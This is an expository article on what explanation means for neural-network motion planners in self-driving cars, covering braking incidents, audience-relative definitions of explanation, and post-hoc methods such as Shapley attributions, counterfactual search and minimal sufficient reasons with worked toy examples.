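# What explanation should mean for neural networks that drive: competing notions and how to test them

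## The driving decision, the network that makes it and the words used about it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. In many designs, a neural network chooses the manoeuvre, such as holding the lane, overtaking or braking. The network learns to make this choice from data instead of following rules that someone wrote out. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make what such networks do understandable to people. Its literature on driving is now large enough to have systematic reviews, but researchers disagree about what counts as explaining a manoeuvre, and some critics doubt that a well-tested car needs explaining at all.

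*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an episode from tests of a car with a learned planner. The car stopped at a traffic cone, and the safety driver, who sits in the car ready to take over, blamed the cone. But the car stopped again when the cone was gone. The study was a collaboration between MIT and the self-driving company Motional, and has since appeared in *Nature*. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) gives a more worrying example of the same kind of failure, in which a car brakes inexplicably and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle.

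In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, whose vehicles had braked suddenly and been hit from behind. Silicon UK's *US Regulator Asks For More Data In Zoox Self-Driving Probe* reports that in the first two incidents the vehicles braked for a road user who was not directly in front of them. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) gives a final count of four collisions, three with injuries. Zoox conceded in its recall notice that the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard".

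People who deal with such a stop have different questions about it. A passenger wants to know whether something is wrong and what the car will do next. A safety driver has a second or two to decide whether to override, and afterwards wants to know whether the car will do the same at that spot tomorrow. An engineer wants to know which component was at fault and what change would prevent a repeat without making the car miss a real obstacle. An investigator asks whether the braking was warranted, how often it happens across the fleet and whether the remedy works. NHTSA requested crash video and documents from Zoox (Claims Journal, 2024), and Zoox also supplied records of hard braking events that its software had commanded. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a research seminar report (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), adds lawyers, insurers and auditors to the list.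 Some of the questions it collects are about the past (why did the system respond that way?) and some are about the future (how will it react to this input?).

An investigation can make considerable progress without explaining any single stop. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers about 695,000 Teslas whose driver-assistance software drew complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead. Many of the complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The agency identified no collisions, and reports fell to 19 in 2025. It closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring action, but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists. It came closest to identifying a cause when it remarked that some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras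 alone.

### From the sensors to the brakes

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, divides driving software into three parts. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings (obstacles, signs, lane markings) and locates the car. Planning and prediction then forecasts where other road users will go and chooses the car's route, behaviour (follow, yield, change lane) and exact path. Control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* (Baier, Christakis and colleagues) divides the process differently, with a separate stage for prediction and risk assessment and a single stage for the decision and control.

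In either division, the choice of manoeuvre comes after perception and prediction and before the car moves its actuators. The motion planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the path to drive, makes this choice. (Kuznietsov and colleagues use "motion planning" only for the finest of their three scales, but the wider sense is more useful here because a learned planner often settles behaviour and path together.) The boundary between perception and planning is not always sharp. MIT's aeronautics department describes learned planners that take in camera and lidar data, build their own summary of the scene and output a trajectory. End-to-end designs go further and use one network for perception and planning, often with a separate controller. That makes the design simpler but errors harder to trace to their source, as Kuznietsov and colleagues point out.

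Tracing matters because the cause of a sudden stop can lie in any stage. Perception may register a shadow as an obstacle. Prediction may forecast that a cyclist will swerve into the lane when the cyclist rides straight on. The planner may brake although both of its inputs were correct, or the controller may brake harder than the planned path required. Zoox's wording suggests a fault in prediction, and the shadows and missing radar in the Tesla complaints suggest one in perception, though NHTSA established neither. If that reading is right, braking may have been a reasonable response to bad information in both cases. An explanation confined to the planner, such as "it braked because a collision was likely", would then describe the planner accurately but miss the fault.

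### States, actions and a policy

The planner's problem has a standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Designers usually add a goal or a numerical reward to define good driving. A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action, π(s). In a learned planner, the network computes π.

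In this example, a car has only two states, "clear" (nothing just ahead) and "close" (something just ahead), and two actions. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| State now | Action | Next state clear | Next state close |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | keep speed | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| clear | brake | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| close | keep speed | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| close | brake | 0.80 | 0.20 |

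The chance that this car will be close to something two steps from now depends on what it does, so it can't be calculated until a policy is fixed. Suppose the policy is to keep speed when clear and brake when close. It uses only two of the four rows, and these describe a Markov chain, a sequence of random events with no choices left in it, with probabilities P(s′ | s, π(s)). Starting from clear, the chance of being close after two steps is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. In the long run the car spends 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or one ninth, of its time close to something. If it never brakes, these figures rise to 0.16 and one quarter.

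A policy that brakes in both states lowers the long-run share to about 2.4%, but it also brakes on an empty road. The chain can be used to calculate the exact effect of this behavior, but not to find out what causes it.

Baier and colleagues analyse driving networks this way on a small grid world called Racetrack. The network receives the current state and returns an action, which leaves a Markov chain to study. They call the MDP of real traffic "dauntingly large". To make it manageable, modellers divide time, space and speed into steps, replace non-linear relationships with linear ones and leave out details such as fuel temperature. A plain MDP also assumes that the policy receives the true state, whereas a car on the road has only the output of its perception system.

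### Why the weights are no answer

The policy of the two-state car fits in two lines of text that anyone can read. A network replaces those lines with arithmetic. In its simplest form, each layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is a list of numbers that describes the state, W and b hold the weights learned in training, and σ is a simple function such as "replace negative values by zero". The output of each layer is the input of the next. The last layer scores each action, and the car takes the one with the highest score.

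A complete and correct answer to why the car braked is therefore that braking scored higher than keeping speed, together with the millions of multiplications that produced the two scores. The safety driver at the cone could not use this answer. He or she wanted to know which feature of the scene made the difference, and the engineer wants to know which change would have reversed the order of the scores. No single weight stands for "cone". Each weight contributes to a great many decisions, and what the network has learned about cones is normally spread over many weights. Kenny and colleagues call such learned policies implicit.

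Access to the code and weights is therefore not the main obstacle. Kuznietsov and colleagues attribute the difficulty to size and abstraction, and note that even a system built entirely from readable parts can grow too large for an auditor to follow. An engineer might instead offer a historical explanation, that the network brakes here because training rewarded braking in scenes like this one. That may well be true, but it does not establish which scenes the network treats as alike, which is what the driver got wrong at the cone.

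### The vocabulary

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow the model's own computation. It is high for the two-state policy and very low for a large network. Explainability is a system's capacity to give explanations of its decisions. A network whose computation nobody can follow may still be explainable in this sense if a second program produces an account of what it did.

Authors use both words inconsistently. Kuznietsov and colleagues define them much as above, warn that an explanation may not reflect the causal chain behind the output, and complain that others treat the words as interchangeable. But they have trouble keeping the two apart themselves. They list a network that detects sun glare as "interpretable by design" because of its heat maps, which a separate calculation produces from the trained network. They also cite a survey by Du and colleagues that treats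 accounts computed after the fact as a kind of interpretability. Greenyer and colleagues noticed that participants in a single seminar used "explainability" differently, and their own definition covers the engineering tools as well as the system. Readers therefore have to check what each paper means by the word.

A system is perspicuous if it is built so that the people who deal with it can understand its behaviour. Holger Hermanns, a computer scientist at Saarland University, popularised the term in this field. In a 2019 keynote at the same seminar, titled "Towards a Science of Perspicuous Computing", he argued that present systems "do not have any built-in concepts to explicate their behaviour". They calculate results and pass them on, and even experts can hardly ever say with good grounds exactly why a system made a decision or who is responsible for a malfunction.

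His examples were the diesel emissions scandal and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Neither involved a neural network, so the complaint is older and broader than the opacity of deep learning. Ordinary code can be just as opaque to drivers, pilots and regulators. The keynote also introduced a research centre on the problem, "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems" (CPEC), which the German Research Foundation funds at Saarbrücken and Dresden. CPEC distinguishes perspicuity from explainability. Its *Racetrack* lists both, along with dependability and robustness, as things that society should require of a network's decisions. Engineers can add an explanation to a finished system, but they have to design for perspicuity from the start.

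An explanation is faithful if it is true of what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The driver's explanation that the car stopped for the cone was plausible, since cars ought to stop for cones. Removing the cone was an intervention, a deliberate change made to test whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts. The car still stopped, so the prediction failed. This shows only that the cone was not necessary for the car to stop. The cone might have contributed to the first stop and something else to the second. Still, a driver who kept believing that the cone was the reason would have expected the wrong thing at every later stop.

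"Plausible" is sometimes a term of suspicion, but Hermanns uses it as praise when he regrets that systems lack the means to make their behaviour plausible to users. Whether the decision was good is a separate question. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a decision justifiable if someone can explain why it was good without explaining how the system computed it. A stop for a pedestrian can be justifiable even if the network reacted to the pedestrian's shadow, and an investigator who only asks whether the stop was right will not find that out.

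### Two decision makers

In this field, "decision maker" can mean the network that acts, as when Baier and colleagues write of decision-making entities, or the person who must rely on the network, overrule it or approve it. Arguments about explanation often switch between the two meanings. In the Tesla complaints, both the network and the person made decisions in quick succession. The software slowed the car, and the driver typically pressed the accelerator to override it. An explanation's faithfulness concerns the network, but its usefulness depends on the person, what they have to decide and how much time they have.

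The person's role also changes with the level of automation. At level 3 of the usual scale, which runs from 0 to 5, a driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the car does not depend on anyone inside it to step in. The people who make decisions about such a car are mostly in engineering teams or regulators' offices, and they can take weeks over a question that the safety driver had to settle at once. Some people affected by a driving decision never receive an explanation. In the Zoox case, NHTSA was most worried about the road users behind the cars, who had no way to anticipate the braking.

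There are five main views on explaining the decisions of driving networks. The first is that an explanation must make a particular person understand the decision. The second is that the trained network should be left as it is and an explanation of each decision computed afterwards. Some researchers hold a third view, that the network should be built so that the reasons people read are part of the computation that selects the action. People who work with models like the two-state car hold a fourth, that explaining a policy means measuring how it behaves, specifically where it fails, how often and under which conditions. The fifth is that a car with a good enough record in testing needs no explanation.

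Four questions divide these views:

1. Are the explanations true of the network, or only convincing?
2. Do findings from toy driving worlds still hold for realistic driving systems?
3. Do people who receive explanations make better decisions than people who do not?
4. What do approval bodies and accident investigators need in order to do their work?

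## Explanation as what a particular person comes to understand

One view is that something counts as an explanation only if it makes someone understand. The same display message or sensor log can therefore explain a car's stop to one reader but not to another. Much of the work behind this view comes from one group of computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists around Saarland University, including Hermanns. Their papers share several authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

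Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, applied the idea to requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that specifies what a system must do and how well. A non-functional requirement is a quality such as speed or security, as opposed to a function such as changing lanes. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed modelling explainability in one diagram with the system's other qualities, to limit conflicts between them. Explainability might conflict with security, for example, if a message that teaches passengers how the car recognises obstacles also helps someone who wants to fool it.

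### The definition and its parts

Bohlender and Köhl, who also co-wrote the requirements paper, define explanation in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019). They developed the definition with a working group at the seminar that Greenyer and colleagues reported on. A representation E of some information is an explanation of X for a target group G if and only if any representative member of G who processes E thereby comes to understand X.

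X is the aspect of the system that someone does not understand. It can be an event, a decision, the system's behaviour under certain conditions, or how to achieve something with the system.

The difference between I and E is easiest to see in Bohlender and Köhl's example of a navigation system that has to find the fastest way home. The system takes the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident in between. An engineer who reads the log of traffic messages understands the detour. An average driver would get nothing from the log but would understand the detour from an accident symbol at the right place on the map. Only the symbol is therefore an explanation for drivers, although the log carries the same information.

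G is a group because a requirement that varied with every individual would be of little use to a designer. Its representative members have the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so the accident symbol can still count as an explanation if one driver doesn't recognise it. Designers have a lot of freedom in deciding what is typical. For example, a spoken message explains nothing to a deaf passenger, but this doesn't count against the message if the designers assumed that a representative passenger can hear.

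Bohlender and Köhl remark that information theory sets a minimum size for an explanation and therefore a minimum time to process it. If a car's stop has eight equally likely causes, for example, a message that identifies the right one must carry at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. For someone who only needs to know whether the hazard is real, one bit is enough, and a tone can deliver it.

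They treated such limits as an optional extension, a context in which the person has to process E. Later papers make the context part of the requirement. The basic requirement in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) is that a system be explainable for a group G, in a context C, with respect to X. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) adds the form of the explanation, its level of detail and criteria for checking it. A requirement for a robotaxi might then be that, within ten seconds of an unplanned stop, a message on the rear screen lets nine out of ten adult passengers say whether the car will drive on by itself.

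On this account, a system is explainable if some means can produce such an E. The means can be the car, a separate program or a human expert. A car that gives its passengers no explanation would still be explainable to a regulator if the manufacturer's engineers could work out from its records why it stopped.

### From understanding to a need

People usually want to understand a car for some further purpose. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, describe how explanations can serve such purposes. A method of explanation provides information, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects whether the person's need is satisfied. If it isn't, the designers have to change the method. The same information may produce less understanding in someone who is short of time or busy with something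 else. Langer and colleagues collected nearly thirty such needs from more than 100 publications, including safety, trust and legal compliance. Most of the publications only claimed that explanations help to satisfy these needs.

A passenger wants the car to be safe and also wants to know whether it is safe. Langer and colleagues call the car's actual safety "substantial" satisfaction of this need and the passenger's ability to judge it "epistemic" satisfaction. Explanations can always help the passenger judge the car's safety, but they make the car safer only if someone uses them to change it or handle it better. The need can also be satisfied in one way and not the other. For example, a passenger who learns that the car often misjudges cyclists can better decide how far to trust it, and will probably trust it less. On this view the explanation worked, though a company that wants people to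 accept its cars may regret giving it.

### One stop, four people

Suppose a self-driving taxi is being tested with a passenger in the back and a safety driver at the wheel. It brakes hard beside a cyclist. The prediction software had estimated a 40% chance that the cyclist would swerve into the lane, and in such scenes the planner brakes hard when that figure exceeds about 30%. The cyclist rides straight on, and the car behind bumps into the taxi. The figures and the event are invented, but the fault resembles the one Zoox conceded.

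| Person | Aspect to explain | Time available | Sufficient explanation | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why the taxi stopped, and whether something is wrong with it | Up to a minute | "Braked because the cyclist might pull out. Driving on shortly." | Stay in the taxi or call for help |
| Safety driver | Whether the taxi is reacting to a real hazard | A second or two | A mark around the cyclist, with the forecast path, already on the display before the braking | Override or let the taxi brake |
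| Engineer | Which component caused the braking, and what would have prevented it | Days | Logs with the 40% forecast, and a replay in which a forecast of 10% produces no braking | What to change without making the taxi ignore cyclists who do swerve |
| Investigator | Whether the braking was warranted, and how often such stops occur | Weeks or months | The logs and the replay, with a count of similar stops across the fleet and a test of the remedy | Close the case or require a recall |

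The passenger's sentence would not help the safety driver, who has to act before anyone could finish reading it. Most of the explaining therefore has to happen earlier, in training and on previous drives, when drivers form a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and why. The mark on the display can then be very brief because it only has to indicate which part of that mental model applies.

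*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on the social sciences. Contrast and selection, two features of ordinary explanations, account for much of the difference between the rows of the table. Langer and colleagues define contrastive information as information that highlights why event P happened and not event Q. For all four people, P is the hard braking, but Q differs. The passenger compares the braking with driving on, and the safety driver compares it with slowing down gently. The engineer may want to know why the taxi braked for this cyclist after passing the previous one without trouble, and the investigator compares the braking with what a careful human driver would have done. A true answer about one of these comparisons can be of no help to the other three people.

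Selection is the choice of a few causes out of many. On a slide titled "Explanations are Selected," Miller (2020) quotes the line "There are as many causes of x as there are explanations of x." The passenger needs one cause of the stop, the cyclist. The engineer needs the forecast and the level at which the planner reacts to it. To account for the collision, the investigator also needs a cause outside the taxi's software, the gap the driver behind had left.

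Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describe the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, leaving investigators no eyewitnesses to question. The researchers expect an account of what the car observed, and of the rules and signs it acted on, to provide clues to the cause. Under Bohlender and Köhl's stricter definition, the information that the law requires the operator to hand over explains the accident only if it enables investigators to understand why the car didn't stop.

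### A satisfying story that is false

Now suppose the screen had falsely told the passenger that the taxi braked because a child ran into the road. She is relieved, feels that she understands, and stays in her seat. If an explanation only has to satisfy its audience, this one is excellent, and a company could meet its explainability requirement by making things up. Nobody even has to lie, because people can come up with such stories themselves, as the safety driver in the earlier case did with the traffic cone.

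Bohlender and Köhl reply that thinking one understands is not enough. As they use the word, information cannot be false, although a representation can misrepresent it. Faithful explanations carry the relevant information about X, unlike "made up stories". The passenger now has a false belief about why the taxi braked, so she doesn't understand why it did, and the message was not an explanation.

This is a good reply, but it puts a lot of weight on the words "information" and "understand". The one-sentence definition never says that I has to concern the causes of X. For a driving decision, a version that left less to interpretation would have three conditions:

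1. E carries information about what actually produced X.
2. E does not misrepresent that information.
3. Processing E in context C makes representative members of G understand X, which is more than feeling that they do.

Carrying information is a stricter condition than being true. In Bohlender and Köhl's account, a map carries information about the streets because different streets would have led to a different map. By contrast, a taxi's screen might display "Braking for a hazard ahead" at every hard stop. The message would sometimes be true, but it would be the same if the taxi had braked for a shadow, so it carries no information about the cause, and passengers who believe it are right only by luck when they are right. Testers can look for this fault by changing what makes the taxi brake and checking whether the message changes too.

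The audience therefore determines which facts an explanation should include and in what form, but not whether the explanation is true. So studies of passengers can show that people found a message clear or acted on it sensibly, but they can't show that the message was an explanation unless someone also compares it with the network.

It is harder to settle how exact the match has to be. A one-line message leaves out nearly everything, and a simplified model of a network will usually be wrong somewhere. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) nevertheless recommends simplified models as the best route to understanding. They should have the "right fit" with the opaque model and be easy for the intended users to understand. One way to choose the fit is to consider what the person has to decide. "It expected the cyclist to pull out" is strictly false of the taxi,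 whose software rated it more likely that the cyclist would ride on. That error is acceptable for the passenger but not for the engineer, because the sentence hides the number that she may have to change.

Selection creates another problem, because an accurate message can still mislead. "Braked for a cyclist" is true, but it may lead passengers to believe that the cyclist did something dangerous. Checking the message against the network will not reveal this, so evaluators have to find out what people believe after reading it.

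### Measuring understanding without relying on prediction

Asking people whether they understood is a poor way to find out. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, rule out self-reports because these cannot separate a sense of understanding from the abilities that should come with it. They cite Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people consistently overrated how well they understood everyday objects.

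A more objective test is to show people a new scene and ask what the car will do, though predicting correctly is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for understanding. Speith and colleagues point out that people can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs. A safety driver who has seen the taxi brake at the same bus stop twenty times will expect it to brake there again, perhaps without any idea why. Conversely, an engineer may know exactly how the forecast leads to braking and still fail to predict a particular stop, because she cannot tell by eye whether the forecast will be 29% or 31%.

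Speith and colleagues propose six groups of abilities instead, arranged roughly from easy to hard:

- **Recognising:** reading the line on the display as the cyclist's forecast path.
- **Assessing:** judging whether the braking was appropriate.
- **Predicting:** anticipating what the taxi will do beside the next cyclist.
- **Intervening:** knowing what to change so that the taxi drives past.
- **Explaining:** giving the causes of the stop and how they worked together.
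- **Designing:** specifying the parts of such a system and how they function. Training a neural network does not count, because the person who trains it never specifies how it works.

Testing these abilities separately suits the four people better than a single test would. The safety driver mainly has to predict and the engineer mainly has to intervene, while the investigator has to assess and explain. Researchers have already used most of these kinds of task to evaluate explanations of other systems. In one study that Speith and colleagues cite, participants had to find out why a classifier failed and then improve it.

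There are other ways to measure understanding, but people can pass these tests without understanding too. Bohlender and Köhl suggest checking whether an engineer can fix a bug after reading an explanation of it, but warn that she may succeed only because the explanation contained the fix. People can also repeat an explanation they haven't grasped. Speith and colleagues recommend asking them to rephrase it, or to predict what the system would do in a range of counterfactual cases. Prediction can therefore serve as a check on the other measures, though this test is more demanding than the earlier one. The safety driver who blamed the cone could have correctly predicted further stops at that spot for as long as the cone stood there. Asking her what the car would do there without the cone would have exposed the mistake.

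Speith and colleagues discuss objections from Krishnan, who doubts that it is worth trying to define understanding. She thinks that vague terms such as "explainability" and "understanding" cause more problems than they solve, and that researchers who want fair or safe systems should pursue those goals directly. For driving, that would mean checking whether safety drivers override at the right moments rather than what they understand. Speith and colleagues answer that we need a separate account of understanding to say how an explanation is supposed to contribute to such a goal. Their answer is convincing for the engineer, who will have to deal with faults that no one has tested for, but less so for the passenger, whose needs are limited to a few decisions that experimenters can observe.

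Explainability can also be tested without human subjects. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber express explainability as a logical formula about whether an agent knows why an observation occurs, which can then be verified for a multi-agent system. In such logics, an agent knows something if it is true in every run of the system that looks the same to that agent as the actual run. If the taxi brakes for both cyclists and shadows, and the two cases look alike to the passenger, she cannot know which caused the stop, however well she reasons. Such a check could prove that a display provides too little information, but not that it provides enough for real people, because the agent in the formula instantly draws every possible inference, while a safety driver has a second or two.

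## Explanation as an account computed after the decision

The passenger, the safety driver, the engineer and the investigator each need a different explanation of why the car stopped, and building a separate network for each of them would be impractical. Post-hoc explanations avoid this problem because they come from a separate procedure or output rather than from the step that selects the action. A company can then train whichever network drives best and explain its decisions to each person in a suitable form.

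Computing the explanation after the decision has practical advantages beyond performance. Many of the procedures only need to feed situations to the network and record its actions. An investigator can therefore use them on a supplier's network without seeing its weights, or months after a crash if the car stored its inputs. Developers can improve the explanations without changing software that a regulator has already approved, and a bug in a separate explanation program can't make the car swerve.

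A car can drive well for years with wrong explanations, because the driving doesn't depend on them. So it matters exactly what must be true of the network for an explanation to be correct, and what observation would refute it. Both differ among the four main kinds of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals, minimal sufficient reasons and text.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution takes a score that the network computed and divides it among the network's inputs. For example, a heat map over a camera image can be an attribution that gives each pixel or region a number. The best-known method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

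Suppose a car on a toy track has only two inputs, its distance to the wall ahead (2 or 10 cells) and its speed (1 or 4 cells per step). The table gives invented figures for two networks, each showing the score for braking minus the score for keeping speed. The car brakes when the difference is positive.

| Wall distance | Speed | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
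| 10 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The car is now 2 cells from the wall at speed 4, and both networks brake with a margin of 5. An attribution needs a baseline for comparison, here a distant wall and a low speed. Let v(S) be the margin when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. If N is the set of all n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

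φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that does not contain i. In words, switch the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the margin rises when input i switches.

Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. In Network A, switching the wall distance first raises the margin by 3 (from −4 to −1), and switching it after the speed raises the margin by 7 (from −2 to 5). Its Shapley value is the average, 5. The same calculation for speed gives rises of 2 and 6, so its Shapley value is 4. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the baseline margin and the actual one, which here is 9.

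Network B has the same attributions. The wall distance contributes 6 or 4 and the speed 5 or 3, so the averages are again 5 and 4. But Network A brakes only if the wall is near and the car is fast, while Network B brakes if either is true. An engineer who reads "wall 5, speed 4" can't tell which network she has, because averaging over the orders removes the information about how the inputs combine.

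The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a distant wall and a speed of 4, the wall distance gets all 7 points in Network A and the speed gets none, because the car's speed no longer differs from the baseline. Both this attribution and the earlier one are correct. The earlier one compares the braking with driving slowly far from the wall, and this one compares it with driving fast far from the wall, so readers need the baseline to know what an attribution explains.

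Exact calculation is feasible only when there are few inputs. Two inputs need four queries to the network, but 30 need more than a billion, so for camera images the software estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Some combinations are unlike anything on a road, such as half a cyclist on a background from another scene, and a network's score for such an image may not reveal much about how it drives.

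Anyone who can query the network can check an attribution. An input that doesn't change the score in any combination must get zero, so a heat map that highlights a tree is wrong if altering the tree never changes the score, whatever else is in the scene. The car may still have braked without a highlighted input, although people often take an attribution to mean that it would not have. In Network B, both inputs get large shares, but the car still brakes when only one of them returns to its baseline. In small worlds where experimenters know the true causes, attributions have failed tests of this sort.

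### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the policy to act otherwise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced the approach for automated decisions in general, treat it as a search for the smallest change that is enough. For a policy π in state s, the problem is to

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′,

where a′ is the action that someone expected and d measures how much two states differ. Their method turns the condition into a penalty and minimises λ(f(s′) − y′)² + d(s, s′). Here f is the network's output, y′ is the desired output, and λ sets how much reaching it counts.

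Counterfactuals can distinguish the two toy networks. Network A would have kept its speed if the car had been slower or the wall further away, while Network B would have done so only if both had changed. The counterfactual that the search returns for Network A depends on d. If one unit of speed counts the same as one cell of distance, slowing from 4 to 1 is a change of 3 and moving the wall is a change of 8, so the explanation is "it would have kept its speed if it had been moving at speed 1". If a unit of speed counts three times as much, the changes are 9 and 8, and the explanation becomes "it would have kept its speed if the wall had been 10 cells away".

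Driving adds another difficulty because the car's current state limits which states it can reach next. Suppose the car is 2 cells from the wall at speed 4 and can lose only one unit of speed per step. It will cover 3 cells in the next step and hit the wall. The state "2 cells from the wall at speed 1" has nearly the same features as the present one, but the car can't reach it. The counterfactual is still true of the policy and may be useful to an engineer, but it does not help anyone who wants to know what could still make the car act differently.

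Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present state x to a state x′ in which the policy chooses a′. They score each sequence on three criteria, and lower is better for all of them:

- **Reachability:** R = the number of actions in A.
- **Stochastic certainty:** S = 1 − P(π(x′) = a′), where the probability covers the different states that the same actions may lead to when the surroundings change by chance.
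- **Fidelity:** F = 1 − the product of the probabilities with which the policy would itself choose each action in A. Gajcin and Dusparic derive these probabilities from the network's estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

The search minimises L = αR + βF + γS, where R is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the user chooses the weights α, β and γ. In an invented example, the policy gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to three successive actions. Their product is 0.36, so F is 0.64. If the policy then chooses a′ in 8 of 10 simulated runs, S is 0.2. Fidelity measures whether the route to x′ is typical of the policy. It differs from faithfulness, because a counterfactual can be true of the network even if the policy would hardly ever take that route.

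Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER in two grid worlds against GANterfactual-RL, which uses a generative network to turn the present state into a similar one where the agent should act differently. In one of these worlds, a five-by-five grid, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls grow back in its way. There, the agent chose the requested action in only 58% of the states that GANterfactual-RL produced. It did so in all of RACCER's states, but only because RACCER discards every state that fails this check. RACCER also found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases, most of them cases where a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

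They also recruited 153 people, of whom 121 passed the attention checks. Those who saw RACCER's counterfactuals correctly predicted 76% of the agent's actions in new states, against 71% for the other group. When participants had to pick the agent that suited a given goal, 53% of the RACCER group and 59% of the other group chose correctly, but the difference was not significant. Both groups saw counterfactuals, so the study can't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

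*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, August 2026) compares four methods on a larger problem, a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, in which a network with 38 inputs decides how many bikes to move and where. The methods are GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER, and two RACCER variants with a faster search. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind, which investigators would usually want, goes back several steps and looks for past actions that would have led to a different decision.

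| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Over half a day | Under a millisecond | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 s | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 s | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 s | 100% |

The last column is the share of counterfactuals that obeyed simple rules, for example that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested. The task was easier than in the grid worlds because the network had hundreds of actions to choose from and any other action counted as different. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

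At these speeds, the RACCER methods are too slow for a safety driver who has a second or two, but not for an engineer who has days. GANterfactual-RL is fast enough, but nearly a fifth of the states it generated for the bike-sharing task were impossible, and someone would have to filter them out. The RACCER methods also need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, a feature Gajcin and colleagues had to add to theirs. If the simulator models a cyclist badly, a counterfactual about the cyclist may be true in the simulator but false on the road.

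A counterfactual explanation leaves out the other changes that would have altered the decision, and it doesn't describe the computation. But it is easy to refute, because it is false if the network still chooses the original action in state s′. GANterfactual-RL failed this test in 42% of the dragon cases. The claim that the change is the smallest possible is false if a smaller change also alters the decision.

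### Minimal sufficient reasons

A counterfactual identifies a change that would have altered the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that, if held fixed, guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if no input can be removed without losing the guarantee.

For Network A, the minimal sufficient reason for braking consists of both inputs, because the car might keep its speed if either changed. For Network B, the wall distance and the speed are each sufficient alone, so the same decision has two correct minimal reasons. A driver who hears only "because the wall is near" may wrongly conclude that the speed didn't matter.

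Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute such reasons for networks that process images, with a mathematical proof for each. They allow only limited changes to the remaining inputs. Given a network f and an input x, a set of pixels A is a sufficient reason if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ that equals x on A and differs from x by at most ε on every other pixel.

When f outputs a category, such as a manoeuvre, δ is zero, so the output must stay the same. When f estimates a number, δ is the largest acceptable error.

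VeriX goes through the pixels one by one, starting with those that seem to affect the output least. For each pixel, a verification program checks whether any permitted change to it, combined with any permitted changes to the pixels already discarded, could alter the output. If the program proves that none could, VeriX discards the pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation, and the altered image that the program found serves as a counterfactual. On Network B, VeriX would return the wall distance if it tested the speed first, and the speed if it tested the wall distance first. The result is minimal in the sense that no remaining input can be discarded, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set. Finding the smallest set often takes too much computation for large networks.

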